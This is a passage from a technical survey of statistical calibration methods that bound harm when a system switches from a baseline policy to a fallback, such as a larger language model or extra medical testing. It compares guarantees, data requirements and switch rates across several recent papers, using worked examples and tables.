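Each additional test is another chance to approve a dangerous threshold by luck. A Bonferroni correction compensates by dividing δ by the number of thresholds, which makes each test much stricter. For overall harm, with 999 cases, a 2% budget and 100 candidate thresholds, it would allow only 6 harmful cases to remain instead of 12.

Fixed-sequence testing avoids the correction for testing multiple thresholds. The operator orders the thresholds before seeing the calibration outcomes, starting with those most likely to be safe, then tests them in that order and stops at the first one that fails. The procedure can approve a dangerous threshold only if it approves the earliest dangerous one in the sequence, which happens with probability at most δ.

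If the first threshold tested is very strict, it may keep too few cases to pass, which would end the sequence immediately. For a 5% limit at 95% confidence, a threshold must keep at least 59 cases to pass, even if none is harmful. In an experiment on ImageNet photographs, Angelopoulos and colleagues set a 15% limit on errors among the images classified, with 90% confidence and 5,000 calibration images. They left out thresholds that kept fewer than 25 images. A threshold that keeps 25 images can pass with at most one error.

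Two recent routing papers get the order of testing wrong. Uddin and colleagues start with the threshold that keeps the most inputs and move towards stricter ones until one passes. They cite fixed-sequence testing, but that method requires stopping at the first failure, and their search continues. If selective risk were slightly above the limit at every threshold, fixed-sequence testing would wrongly accept a threshold only if the first test passed by luck, whereas their search would do so if any test did. The claimed confidence of 1 − δ therefore doesn't follow.

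Uddin and colleagues' results are consistent with this problem but don't isolate it. With δ at 10%, the measured harm rate exceeded the limit in 12% of the combinations in which the system used the tree when the limit was 20%, in 21% when it was 10%, and in 36% when it was 5%. They attribute the excess at strict limits to small kept samples and borderline cases. Noise in test sets of about 300 cases also contributes.

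Uddin and Bauer (2026), in *Conformal LLM Routing with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees*, apply the same search to two language models from 2023, Mixtral-8x7B and the much more expensive GPT-4. Harm occurs when Mixtral answers wrongly and GPT-4 would have answered correctly, so GPT-4 is exact-safe by definition. Uddin and Bauer defend the search on the grounds that the measured harm rate almost always fell as the threshold became stricter. Even if the true rate never rose, that would not be enough to justify the search, because the upper bound calculated from the kept cases can still rise and fall. The operator would also have to check that every stricter threshold in a range chosen in advance passes.

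On school mathematics problems with a 30% limit on the harm rate, their method, which includes a statistical margin, kept 36.7% of questions with Mixtral and had a harm rate of 28.0%. Choosing the threshold by its measured rate alone kept 59.6% but exceeded the limit, with a harm rate of 31.7%. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the limit was 20%, and the two methods kept 90.3% and 92.6% of questions, with harm rates of 19.1% and 19.6%. These results show how many more questions a statistical margin excludes when the score is weak, but they come from a single split of the data, which can't confirm 90% confidence.

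Bai and Jin control a different version of selective risk with a method called SCoRE, which needs only exchangeability. It processes a batch of m new inputs together and bounds the expected value of

(total loss on the kept inputs) / (number of kept inputs),

counting a batch with no kept inputs as zero. For each input j with loss Lⱼ, the method computes a non-negative number Eⱼ from the scores and the calibration losses, built so that the expected value of Lⱼ·Eⱼ is at most 1. A high Eⱼ is evidence that the loss is low. The method then finds the largest k for which at least k inputs have Eⱼ ≥ m/(βk), and keeps the baseline on those inputs.

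For each kept input, 1/k is at most βEⱼ/m, so the input's contribution to the ratio, Lⱼ/k, is at most βLⱼEⱼ/m. Summing these bounds over all m inputs and taking expected values shows that the expected ratio is at most β.

Counting empty batches as zero weakens the guarantee when batches are small. If a system handles inputs one at a time, keeps a fifth of them and causes harm on 5% of those it keeps, its batch average is 1%, the same as its harm rate over all inputs. With 50 independent inputs per batch, an empty batch would be extremely rare, and the average would be close to 5%. SCoRE therefore suits a laboratory choosing compounds from a list better than a service that must answer each request as it arrives.

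An operator cannot tell from a limit on selective risk how often the baseline will run. Yu and Liu (2026), in *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control*, give three bounds that hold together with confidence 1 − δ: selective risk stays below a limit, the share of inputs kept stays above a floor, and the net benefit, after subtracting a penalty for each abstention, stays above a calculated value. The method selects a setting from a finite list fixed in advance and returns "infeasible" if none qualifies. It works with non-monotone losses and losses that measure severity.

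These features require a lot of data. Suppose there is a list of 35 settings, 95% confidence, a 5% limit and a threshold that keeps a fifth of inputs. Even if no kept case were harmful, the formula for selective risk would require about 3,000 calibration cases, while the exact binomial test of that one threshold would require about 300. Yu and Liu found large gains over a Hoeffding-based method on some image tasks, and on one of them 22 percentage points more inputs were kept. The Hoeffding-based method did better on another task, which had a yes-or-no loss.

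| Method | What it bounds | What it assumes | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learn then Test | selective risk at the chosen threshold, with confidence 1 − δ | independent cases, and an order of testing fixed in advance | the first threshold must keep enough cases |
| SCoRE (Bai and Jin) | the expected ratio of loss to kept inputs in a batch | exchangeable cases | equals overall harm when the batch is a single input |
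| Joint certificate (Yu and Liu) | selective risk, share kept and net benefit, with joint confidence 1 − δ | independent cases, three data splits and a finite list of settings | needs far more data |
| Routing (Uddin and colleagues; Uddin and Bauer) | selective risk, with a claimed confidence of 1 − δ | exchangeable cases as stated, though the binomial test needs independence | the search order invalidates the claimed confidence |

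### When a score is good enough to keep any inputs

An exact-safe fallback can always meet a budget for overall harm, if necessary by handling every input, but it can't always meet a budget for selective risk. In the three-group example, the operator can reduce overall harm to 0.5% by letting the baseline handle 50% of inputs, all from the safest group. But no threshold reduces selective risk to 0.5%, because the baseline causes harm on 1% of inputs even in that group.

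Uddin and colleagues derive the general condition. Let p be the baseline's overall harm rate. Suppose a threshold keeps a share a of the harmless inputs and a share b of the harmful ones. Its selective risk is pb/(pb + (1 − p)a), which is at most β exactly when

a/b ≥ C, where C = p(1 − β)/((1 − p)β).

If the baseline harms 4.7% of inputs and the limit is 2%, C is 2.4. There must then be a threshold that keeps harmless inputs at 2.4 times the rate at which it keeps harmful ones. If C is 1 or less, the baseline already meets the limit.

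An operator can compute C before building a score. Uddin and Bauer did so for ten cheaper language models with GPT-4 as the fallback, and they consider values above 2 typically unachievable with a simple score. Claude 2 had a C of 0.17 on the mathematics problems, so it needed no routing there. Code Llama 34B had a C of 2.75 on mathematics and 10.92 on general knowledge. Part of that difference arises because the limit was 30% for mathematics and 20% for general knowledge. With a 20% limit on both, the mathematics figure would be 4.7.

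A suitable threshold must exist if the AUROC is high enough. The AUROC is the area under the curve of a against b across all thresholds. If no threshold satisfies the condition, the whole curve lies below the line a = Cb, so the AUROC is less than 1 − 1/(2C) when C is above 1. An AUROC at or above that value, about 0.79 when C is 2.4, is therefore sufficient.

The AUROC doesn't have to reach the sufficient level, because one small region of reliably safe inputs is enough for the system to keep some inputs. In one tabular-data test, the score's AUROC was 0.57 and the sufficient level was 0.76, yet the system kept 24% of inputs with an average harm rate of 15%, under a limit of 20%. In another test, the tree counted as safe only if it beat the forest by at least one point, which was true of 16% of inputs. C was 21, and the system kept nothing despite an AUROC of 0.70.

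A suitable threshold may exist even when there are too few calibration cases to certify it. For a 2% limit at 95% confidence, the kept region must contain at least 149 calibration cases. If that region covers a tenth of all inputs, the operator needs about 1,490 calibration cases in total, and more if any case in the region is harmful.

### Thresholds for known groups

A system can meet its overall harm budget while harming a small group far more often than everyone else. If the operator knows each person's group when the system acts, they can address this by calibrating a separate threshold on each group's cases. The theorem from the previous section then applies within each group, as long as the group's calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable and the fallback is exact-safe.

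Limiting harm in every group requires more switching than limiting average harm. Suppose the three groups in the running example are groups of people, and the operator wants harm of at most 2% in each. The system can avoid switching for all inputs from the first group, 40% from the second and about 7% from the third. Overall harm is then 1.3%, and the system switches 21% of inputs, compared with 9% when the 2% limit applies only to the average across all groups.

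Each group also needs its own calibration data. If 990 cases divide evenly among ten groups, each group has 99. This is enough to bound average harm at 2% while leaving one harmful calibration case out of the fallback. But the true harm rate in a group has a standard deviation of 1.4 percentage points and a 9% chance of exceeding 4%. Guaranteeing a rate of at most 2% with 95% confidence takes more than 99 cases, so every group would go entirely to the fallback. Each group would need 149 cases, or 263 if the operator wanted 95% confidence that all ten groups met the limit. A random sample would have to contain about 14,900 cases to include 149 from a group that makes up 1% of inputs. Collecting extra cases from that group alone would require fewer cases in total, and it is valid because the extra cases affect only that group's threshold.

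Uddin and Bauer acknowledge that some of the 57 topics in the general-knowledge test may have harm rates above their overall limit. Their calibration set averaged about 37 questions per topic. If all 37 were kept, at most 3 (8%) could be harmful for the topic to be certified at a 20% limit with 90% confidence. The harm rate across all kept questions was 19%, so for most topics, many more questions would probably have had to go to GPT-4.

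People often belong to several groups at once. Five yes-or-no characteristics make 32 combinations, and calibrating a separate threshold for each would take 4,768 cases, at 149 per combination. With an exact-safe fallback, the operator can instead calibrate one threshold for each overlapping group and use the lowest threshold among the groups a person belongs to. Lowering a threshold never adds harm, so every group's bound still holds. This takes 149 cases per group, not per combination, but causes more switching.

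Dividing people into ever smaller groups doesn't lead to a guarantee for each individual. No finite calibration set can rule out that the baseline always causes harm at one particular input, so a rule with such a guarantee would have to switch almost everyone to the fallback. For example, if the baseline always harmed a kind of patient found once in a million, a calibration set of 999 cases would contain no such patient 99.9% of the time.

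Further assumptions can rule out such hidden dangers. For example, the operator might assume that the probability of harm differs by only a limited amount between similar patients, so that data on one patient is informative about others like them. The guarantee would then depend on that assumption, which the same calibration data can't fully check.

### Comparing the guarantees

The table uses a 2% limit throughout, and 95% confidence where a confidence level applies. It assumes the fallback is completely safe. The switch rates are for the three-group example, with ties broken at random. They assume ample data unless the table gives a number of cases.

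| What the guarantee promises | Over what randomness | Data needed | Switch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected harm is at most 2% of all inputs | calibration sets and new inputs | 49 exchangeable cases | 9% |
| True harm at the deployed threshold is at most 2% | calibration sets, with 95% confidence | 149 independent cases | about 18% with 999 cases, 10% with 4,999 |
| Expected harm per kept input in a batch is at most 2% | calibration sets and batches of new inputs | exchangeable cases, and the whole batch before any decision | about 10% for large batches |
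| True selective risk at the deployed threshold is at most 2% | calibration sets, with 95% confidence | 149 independent kept cases | above 10%, approaching it as data grow |
| Expected harm is at most 2% in each named group | calibration sets and new members of the group | 49 exchangeable cases per group | 21% |
| Harm is at most 2% for every individual input | calibration sets and the outcome for that input | no finite number without further assumptions | close to 100% |

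## Calibrating when the fallback can itself cause harm

Many useful fallbacks, such as larger language models and human reviewers, also make mistakes. If the fallback sometimes does harm where the baseline would not, the proof that calibration keeps expected harm within ε no longer works. The operator can then either bound harm relative to the fallback, which needs no new assumptions about the score, or accept a bound slightly above ε.

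### How reversals break monotonicity

For each case z, let I₀ be 1 if the baseline's action would cause harm and 0 otherwise, and let Iₛ be the same for the fallback. Joshi and colleagues write the loss at threshold τ as

L(z; τ) = Iₛ + W · 1{s(x) < τ}, where W = I₀ − Iₛ.

The first term is the harm the fallback would cause, and the second is the change in harm from keeping the baseline instead. W is 1 if only the baseline does harm, −1 if only the fallback does, and 0 if both do or neither does. When the threshold rises past a case's score, its loss changes by W. With a no-worse fallback, W is never −1, so the loss is monotone and never falls as the threshold rises. With any other fallback, some cases are reversals, where W is −1 and the loss falls from 1 to 0 as the threshold passes the score.

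Suppose 1,000 inputs divide as follows.

| Scores | Inputs | Only the baseline does harm | Only the fallback does harm | Both do harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 500 | 5 | 25 | 5 |
| Middle | 300 | 24 | 6 | 6 |
| High | 200 | 64 | 4 | 16 |

Sending every input to the fallback causes 62 harms. Raising the threshold so that the baseline handles the low-scoring inputs reduces the total to 42, because the baseline causes 5 harms on those inputs and the fallback causes 25. If the baseline also handles the middle-scoring inputs, the total rises to 60, and if the system never switches, it reaches 120. Lowering the threshold from the 42-harm setting to zero as a precaution would therefore increase harm by almost half.

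Reversals can also cause the calibration algorithm to fail. For example, with three calibration cases, one new case and a budget of 50%, the algorithm allows harm in at most one of the calibration cases.

| Case | Score | Baseline | Fallback | Threshold set by the other three | If this case is the new one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | safe | harm | 0.6 | switches and suffers harm |
| B | 0.6 | harm | safe | never switch | stays and suffers harm |
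| C | 0.4 | safe | harm | 0.2 | switches and suffers harm |
| D | 0.2 | harm | safe | never switch | stays and suffers harm |

If A is the new case, never switching would harm both B and D, which is one too many. At a threshold of 0.6, the system switches for B and only D is harmed, so the algorithm chooses 0.6. A has a score of 0.8, so the system switches to the fallback, which harms A. Either policy alone would harm two of the four cases, which is within the budget, but the calibrated system harms the new case whichever of the four it is.

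### Bounding the harm added to the fallback's own

The operator can restore monotonicity by counting only the cases in which keeping the baseline makes things worse. Let W⁺ be the larger of W and 0, and define the excess harm as

E(z; τ) = W⁺ · 1{s(x) < τ}.

Excess harm is 1 when the case stays with the baseline, the baseline does harm, and the fallback would not have. It never decreases as τ increases, and it is zero when τ = 0, so the calibration algorithm works on it unchanged. If the operator sets a budget η for excess harm and the cases are exchangeable, expected excess harm is at most η.

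Since W is never larger than W⁺, the total loss L is at most Iₛ + E. Taking expected values gives

expected harm ≤ pₛ + η,

where pₛ is the harm rate the fallback would have if it handled every input. This holds for any fallback and any score fixed before calibration, however poor.

To keep total harm within ε, the operator could set η = ε − pₛ, but would first have to estimate pₛ. It is simpler to put both kinds of harm into one count and choose the largest τ for which

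(cases where the fallback does harm + kept cases where only the baseline does harm + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ ε.

This count is also monotone. As with a no-worse fallback, the bound is ε plus a term that is usually tiny if the fallback's own harm rate is well below ε. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (Aldirawi, Li and Guo, 2026) describes a general technique that replaces each loss with its worst value over all more cautious settings. For a switching rule, it gives exactly this count.

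The system switches more often than it needs to, because the count does not include the reversals avoided by keeping the baseline. In the example with 1,000 inputs, suppose the budget is 7%, or 70 harms. The fallback's 62 harms leave room for 8 more. The system can therefore keep the baseline for the low-score inputs, which add 5 harms, but not for the middle ones, which add 24. If the operator can move the threshold only between groups, the system has to switch 500 inputs, although switching 200 would have kept actual harm at 60.

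A better fallback recovers most of this loss. If the fallback does worse than the baseline on low-scoring inputs in the training data, the operator can define a new fallback that takes the baseline's action on those inputs. Using the new fallback on every input causes 42 harms, and keeping the baseline's action on the middle scores raises the count to 66. The system can then meet the 7% budget by switching only the 200 high-scoring inputs.

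Calibrating on excess harm requires the operator to know what both policies would have done on every calibration input. The X-ray labels provide this, but with two language models the operator has to run both on the calibration questions, including the expensive one. Where the baseline did no harm, excess harm is zero whatever the fallback would have done, so the operator can set τ for a given η by running the fallback only on the baseline's failures. Estimating pₛ still requires a random sample of all inputs. When the action changes the outcome, the operator has to use worst-case estimates like those of Jin and Egami.

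When the operator has no correct answers to calibrate against, *PAC Reasoning* (2025) counts a loss whenever a fast model's answer differs from that of a slower model that reasons at length. This is stricter than excess harm, since it also counts questions that the fast model gets right and the slow one gets wrong. To save computation, the method runs the slow model on a random part of the calibration inputs and weights the results to account for the sampling. It uses fixed-sequence testing, starting from the most cautious threshold, to bound the loss at a chosen confidence level. The default version relies on a normal approximation, so the confidence level is only approximate in small samples. On Arena-Hard, a set of open-ended prompts, a tolerance of 8% led to an average loss of 6% and saved over 40% of the tokens.

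Agreement with the slow model does not measure how good the slow model is. *Anytime Safe PAC Efficient Reasoning* (2026) bounds the loss against the true answer by the tolerance plus the slow model's own error.

### Conformal Arbitrage

*Conformal Arbitrage* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) uses a relative loss of this kind to divide work between a cheap model and a more reliable "guardian". The paper tests the method on TruthfulQA, using 684 multiple-choice questions built around common misconceptions, with GPT-4.1 nano as the cheap model and the full GPT-4.1 as the guardian (both from 2025).

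The cheap model gives each of the four options a confidence score from 0 to 1, and the system shortlists every option within λ of the highest score. If only one option qualifies, the system returns it. Otherwise, the guardian picks from the shortlist. A question counts as a loss if the guardian would have answered it correctly from the full list but the shortlist omits the right answer. Raising λ never removes an option from the shortlist, so it never increases the loss. With a loss budget of 10%, expected accuracy is at most ten percentage points below the guardian's.

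Overman and Bayati randomly split the questions into 400 for calibration and 284 for testing, and repeated this 30 times. The last column compares the system with a router that chose models randomly and had the same average cost.

| Budget | Accuracy | Cost per 1,000 questions | Questions sent to the guardian | Accuracy compared with random routing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap model only | 55.9% | $0.03 | 0% | |
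| 25% | 62.1% | $0.19 | 28% | −1.1 points |
| 20% | 67.2% | $0.23 | 34% | +1.9 points |
| 15% | 71.4% | $0.30 | 45% | +2.9 points |
| 10% | 76.6% | $0.41 | 62% | +3.1 points |
| 5% | 80.6% | $0.52 | 79% | +1.6 points |
| Guardian only | 83.3% | $0.62 | 100% | |

Accuracy fell by less than the budget every time. With a 10% budget, for instance, it was 6.7 points below the guardian's. The drop was probably smaller than the budget partly because the loss doesn't count questions that the guardian gets wrong and the cheap model gets right.

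Random routing did better at the loosest budget, 25%, because the shortlists were too short. They averaged 1.5 options, so the cheap model had often eliminated the right answer before the question reached the guardian. When Overman and Bayati let the guardian choose from all four options on the same questions, accuracy rose from 62.1% to 68.7%, 4.6 points above random routing, and the cost rose by about a tenth. This version is closer to an ordinary switch, and the original bound still holds because the guardian's own choice is available whenever the guardian is called.

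The gains depend on the models and the questions. With GPT-4.1 mini as the cheap model, a 2.5% budget matched the guardian's accuracy to within chance at 39% lower cost. On MMLU, random routing did slightly better at budgets of both 5% and 25%.

A relative loss can also leave out harm caused by the guardian. In another experiment, each prompt had two possible replies, and people labeled how severely each one violated safety rules. The guardian always picked the reply with the less severe violation, and the loss was how much more severe the chosen reply's violation was than that. The guardian's loss was therefore always zero, even when both replies were harmful. A user needs to know how much harm the guardian itself causes, as well as the budget.

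Other guarantees omit the fallback's harm entirely. In *Compositional Conformal Risk Control for Multi-Stage LLM Cascades*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) pass each question through three language models in turn. The first model whose confidence reaches its threshold supplies the answer. If none does, the system returns the most confident of the three answers. The guarantee covers only wrong answers that a model accepted, so errors in this last step count as zero. A cascade that rejected every answer would therefore have zero measured error even if most of its final answers were wrong. Sun and colleagues also report final accuracy, which includes errors from the last step, but their 45% budget doesn't limit those errors.

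### Accepting a small excess over the budget

An operator who wants credit for avoided reversals has to calibrate on the original loss, which isn't monotone. Three recent results bound how far expected harm can then exceed ε.

Angelopoulos measures how much the threshold depends on any single case. As in the proof for monotone losses, take N = n + 1 cases and let τ₋ᵢ be the threshold set without case i. Let τ_ref be the threshold from a reference procedure that sees all N cases. The procedure is β-stable if, in expectation,

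(1/N) Σᵢ L(zᵢ; τ₋ᵢ) ≤ (1/N) Σᵢ L(zᵢ; τ_ref) + β.

When the cases are exchangeable and neither procedure depends on their order, the left side is the expected harm of the deployed threshold. So if the reference keeps expected harm within ε − β, the deployed threshold keeps it within ε. For a monotone loss, β is zero. In the four-case example, a reference computed from all the cases never switches to the fallback and leads to harm in half of them, while the leave-one-out thresholds lead to harm in all of them, so β is 50 percentage points.

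The operator can estimate β by resampling N cases from the calibration set with replacement, computing the difference between the two sides, and averaging over many draws. The operator then calibrates with ε − β as the budget. Angelopoulos tried this on a photograph classifier that abstains when its confidence is low, with 1,000 calibration images and a target of 90% accuracy on the images it classifies. The estimate of β was 0.006, and the correction raised accuracy from just under 90% to slightly over. Nobody has proved that the resampling estimate is reliable for this purpose, so a small value is encouraging evidence and a large one is a reason to use excess harm instead.

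Joshi and colleagues prove a bound for the switching rule itself. They sort the N cases by score and track the number of harms as the threshold rises. Each case changes the count by its W, so the count moves like a random walk, and the algorithm picks the last point at which the count is within budget. Leaving out one case shifts the count by at most one, so the threshold can move a long way only if a long run of consecutive cases has W values that add up to 1 or less.

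Such runs are rare if switching helps on average at every score. The drift condition makes this precise. Among inputs with score z, switching must avert at least a·zᵇ expected harms per input, for some constants a > 0 and b ≥ 0. The expected length of the longest such run then grows only like log n. Since the two thresholds can treat a case differently only if its score lies between them, expected harm for large n is at most

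ε + C · log(n + 1)/(n + 1).

The proof also requires independent cases, scores without ties, a fallback whose harm rate is below ε, and a baseline whose harm rate is above ε.

The constant C is large. In the paper, it is 48/λ², where λ is the benefit that the drift condition guarantees near the bottom of the score range. More exactly, λ = a·ζᵇ for a score ζ so low that at most a fraction (ε − pₛ)/8 of inputs score below it. Even if λ had its highest possible value of 1, meaning that above ζ the baseline always did harm and the fallback never did, the bound on the excess with 5,000 calibration cases would be 8.2 percentage points. If λ were 0.1, the bound would be a hundred times larger and would rule nothing out. The theorem explains why the excess should shrink quickly, but an operator can't use these constants to choose a safety margin.

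Aldirawi and colleagues make no assumption about the score. They require independent cases, a list of m thresholds fixed before calibration, and a fallback whose average harm is at most ε. For a yes-or-no loss, expected harm is then at most ε + D, where

D = √(log(2m)/(2n)) + 1/(2√(2n·log(2m))).

This margin covers the risk that an unsafe threshold passes by luck, which grows with the number of thresholds tested. With 99 calibration cases and a 10% budget, a threshold with a true harm rate of 15% passes about 6% of the time. If such thresholds passed or failed independently, expected harm would be 6.9% with 10 of them, 10.6% with 20 and 14.3% with 50. With 999 cases, each one has less than a two-in-a-million chance of passing.

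| Calibration cases | Excess allowed by the finite-grid bound (100 thresholds) | Excess allowed by the drift bound if λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5.6 points | 33 points |
| 5,000 | 2.5 points | 8.2 points |
| 10,000 | 1.8 points | 4.4 points |
| 50,000 | 0.80 points | 1.0 points |
| 100,000 | 0.56 points | 0.55 points |

Aldirawi and colleagues also prove a matching lower bound. For some distributions that meet their conditions, the excess is at least a constant times √(log(m)/n), as long as log m is no larger than n. No proof can therefore improve the rate for this selection rule in general. However, their theorem allows a case's loss to rise and fall many times across the list. In a switching system, each case's loss changes at most once, and Joshi and colleagues use this property, among others, to get a faster rate.

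To bring expected harm back to ε, the operator can calibrate to a budget of ε − D, provided that the fallback's own harm is also below ε − D. For a 2% budget and 100 thresholds, D is at least as large as the budget until there are about 8,000 cases. In a test on object detection with a 33% target, 2,500 calibration images and 200 thresholds, the adjusted target was about 29%. The most cautious setting had an average loss of about 32%, above the adjusted target, so the condition for the exact guarantee appears to have failed. The correction still reduced the share of random splits in which the measured loss exceeded 33%, from 48% to about 1%.

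An operator can check some of these conditions with labelled data. Harm rates for the two policies are easy to measure, and the operator controls the threshold list. The operator can test the drift condition by grouping held-out cases by score and averaging W in each group. A clearly negative average disproves the condition, but a positive one doesn't prove it, because the condition must also hold at arbitrarily low scores, where the benefit may be tiny. If the two policies differ in harm on a fifth of the cases, the average over 500 cases has a standard error of about two percentage points, which is too large to detect a benefit of one point.

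### Experiments without a safe fallback

Joshi and colleagues set a 10% harm budget in an X-ray run with a cutoff of 4, where no action is exact-safe, and used the action with the lowest estimated harm as the fallback. The baseline alone caused harm 18% of the time and the fallback alone 6%. The switching rule reached 10% by switching 9% of images, compared with 22% for random switching. Its average loss (0.81) was lower than that of the baseline (1.23) or the fallback (1.01) alone, which is possible because each policy does better on different images.

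In a test on artificial data, harm averaged 18.6% across cutoffs from 3.5 to 6, against a budget of 18%. The excess is small enough to be due to chance, but the theory also permits an excess of this kind.

The question-routing experiment is a harder test because the fallback, Qwen3-32B in thinking mode, is wrong 23.4% of the time. The questions came from MMLU-Pro, a multi-subject multiple-choice test, and the results imply an error rate of about 41% for the baseline, Qwen3-4B. Random routing set the share of questions sent to Qwen3-32B from the calibration error rates, then picked the questions at random. Computation is measured in trillions of arithmetic operations per question.

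| Error budget | Sent to the large model | Sent under random routing | Computation | Computation under random routing | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 78% | 91% | 138 | 158 | 12% |
| 30% | 48% | 63% | 93 | 115 | 19% |
| 35% | 25% | 36% | 57 | 69 | 18% |

The saving is smallest at a 25% budget because that budget is only 1.6 percentage points above the large model's error rate. Most questions therefore have to go to the large model, however well the score ranks them. With the weaker Qwen3-1.7B as the baseline, the saving ranged from 6% at a 25% budget to 23% at a 50% budget.

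Measured error, averaged over 20 repetitions, matched the budget to the nearest percentage point in every row. This is good evidence that any excess was small in this setting, but it isn't a guarantee, and Joshi and colleagues say they did not verify the theorem's conditions here. The two error rates are on the required sides of each budget, but the drift condition remains untested. The score may also break the rule against ties, because every question with a negative estimated benefit gets a score of exactly zero.

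The finite-grid bound would avoid both problems if the operator fixed 100 thresholds in advance. With 5,000 calibration questions, the margin is 2.5 points. Guaranteeing a 30% error rate would mean calibrating to 27.5%, which is feasible. Guaranteeing 25% would mean calibrating to 22.5%, which is below the large model's own error rate, so the bound couldn't provide that guarantee. Excess-harm calibration doesn't need this margin. If the large model's true error rate is 23.4%, an excess budget of 1.6 points keeps expected error within 25%, but it sends more questions to the large model.

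## Measuring and reducing unnecessary fallback

A system can stay within any harm budget by sending every input to a fallback that causes no harm, so a low harm rate doesn't show that the system is switching sensibly. To judge that, the operator has to measure how often the system switches, how many of those switches prevented no harm, and what was lost with each one.

### The cost formulas

The switch rate q is the share of all inputs that go to the fallback:

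q = P(s(X) ≥ τ).

The operator can read it from the system's logs without knowing any outcomes. Unnecessary fallback u is the share of all inputs that switch although the baseline would have done no harm:

u = P(s(X) ≥ τ and ℓ(π₀(X), Y) < c).

Measuring u directly requires labelled cases, or a review of a random sample of the switched ones.

Let d be the average change in loss per switch, that is, the average of ℓ(πₛ(X), Y) − ℓ(π₀(X), Y) over the switched inputs. Switching then changes the average loss over all inputs by q·d. The same formula gives the average change in money spent, waiting time or computation if the operator substitutes that quantity for the loss.

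For an exact-safe fallback, there is a shortcut to u. Let p₀ be the baseline's harm rate and h the harm rate with switching. Only inputs left with the baseline can suffer harm, so each averted harm corresponds to one switched input on which the baseline would have done harm. These needed switches make up p₀ − h of all inputs, and the rest are unnecessary:

u = q − (p₀ − h).

If the threshold uses up the whole budget, h equals ε and u = q − (p₀ − ε).

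The same count shows how good the score has to be. The system must catch p₀ − ε out of every p₀ harmful inputs, which is a fraction

1 − ε/p₀.

Halving the baseline's harm requires catching half of the harmful inputs, and cutting it to a tenth requires catching 90%.

### When harm is rare

Suppose the baseline policy causes harm on 1% of inputs and the budget is 0.1%. The score must then catch 90% of the harmful inputs, and the threshold that achieves this also flags 10% of the harmless ones. Out of 100,000 inputs, the system falls back on 900 harmful inputs and 9,900 harmless ones, and misses 100 harmful inputs. About 92% of the fallbacks are therefore unnecessary.

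| | Baseline would do harm | Baseline would do no harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switched | 900 | 9,900 | 10,800 |
| Kept | 100 | 89,100 | 89,200 |

Because harmless inputs outnumber harmful ones by 99 to 1, flagging 10% of the harmless inputs causes 11 unnecessary switches for each needed one. For the two kinds of switch to be equally common, the score could flag only 0.9% of harmless inputs.

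The ratio depends heavily on the budget. Suppose the scores of harmful and harmless inputs follow normal distributions of equal width, spaced so that catching 90% of the harmful inputs also flags 10% of the harmless ones. This is a strong score, with an AUROC of 0.965.

| Budget | Harmful inputs caught | Unnecessary fallback | Unnecessary switches per needed one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 50% | 0.5% | 1 |
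| 0.2% | 80% | 4.2% | 5 |
| 0.1% | 90% | 9.9% | 11 |
| 0.05% | 95% | 17.7% | 19 |
| 0.01% | 99% | 40.2% | 41 |

The last few harmful inputs are expensive to catch because they look like harmless ones.

A switch can be the right decision even if it turns out to be unnecessary. In the three-group example, the ideal policy switches 9% of inputs and averts 2.7 points of harm, so 70% of its switches are unnecessary. Each of those inputs carried a 30% risk, and nobody could have known which ones would be fine. The operator should therefore compare unnecessary fallback with the lowest level that the available information allows, which is usually well above zero.

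### The X-ray experiment with an exact-safe fallback

Joshi and colleagues describe their X-ray experiment in enough detail to calculate most of these losses. The change in loss from each possible switch is the loss of additional testing minus the baseline action's loss, both given in their loss table.

| Baseline's action | Healthy | Pneumonia | COVID-19 | Lung opacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No action | +6 | −7 | −8 | −9 |
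| Antibiotics | −2 | +3 | −5 | −6 |
| Quarantine | −2 | −4 | +2 | −6 |

At the cutoff of 7, every needed switch reduces the loss by 2 to 9 points. Most unnecessary switches raise it, and testing a healthy patient whom the baseline would have sent home raises it the most. But replacing antibiotics or quarantine with a test for a patient with lung opacity reduces the loss by 6 points, even though the switch counts as unnecessary because a loss of 6 is below the cutoff.

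The next table compares the results at that cutoff with those from testing patients at random. The last row is calculated from the other rows and is not reported in the paper.

| Policy | Harm | Average loss | Images switched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline alone | 4% | 0.53 | 0% |
| Switching with a 2% budget | 2% | 0.63 | 6% |
| Testing every patient | 0% | 3.42 | all |
| Testing patients at random until harm is 2% | 2% | about 2.0 | about half |

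With the 2% budget, switches were needed on 4% − 2% = 2% of images. The switches on another 4% of images, about two-thirds of the total, were unnecessary. These figures are approximate because Joshi and colleagues round each rate to a whole percentage point. If harm with switching was exactly 2%, the baseline's harm could have been from 3.5% to 4.5% and the switch rate from 5.5% to 6.5%, which would put the unnecessary share between 55% and 77%.

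The average loss rose by 0.10 points with 6% of images switched to the fallback, so each switch added about 1.7 points on average. Testing every patient would have added 2.9 points per patient. Switches chosen by the score add less on average because more of them replace a harmful action, which reduces the loss.

### The X-ray experiment without an exact-safe fallback

At cutoffs of 6 or below, no action is exact-safe, so Joshi and colleagues used the action with the lowest estimated harm. They tested cutoffs of 4, 3 and 2 with a 10% budget, and cutoffs of 5 and 6 would give the same results as a cutoff of 4.

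The score was compared with random mixing, which ignores the input and uses the fallback with a fixed probability. That probability was chosen from the calibration cases to keep harm within the budget.

The baseline, Risk-Averse Calibration, also had different settings here. Its list of plausible diagnoses was allowed to omit the true one 1% or 2% of the time, compared with 5% in the exact-safe run. Both methods had a harm rate of 10% in every row.

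| Omission rate | Cutoff | Baseline harm | Fallback harm | Switched by score | Switched at random | Average loss by score | Average loss at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4 | 18% | 6% | 9% | 22% | 0.81 | 1.07 |
| 1% | 3 | 19% | 6% | 11% | 22% | 0.74 | 0.95 |
| 1% | 2 | 24% | 7% | 16% | 19% | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| 2% | 4 | 11% | 6% | 1% | 5% | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| 2% | 3 | 12% | 6% | 2% | 7% | 0.70 | 0.78 |
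| 2% | 2 | 15% | 7% | 6% | 7% | 0.61 | 0.64 |

In the first row, switching 9% of images reduced harm by 8 points, so nearly nine in ten switches were useful, compared with one in three in the exact-safe run. With the least favourable rounding, the share would still be about three-quarters.

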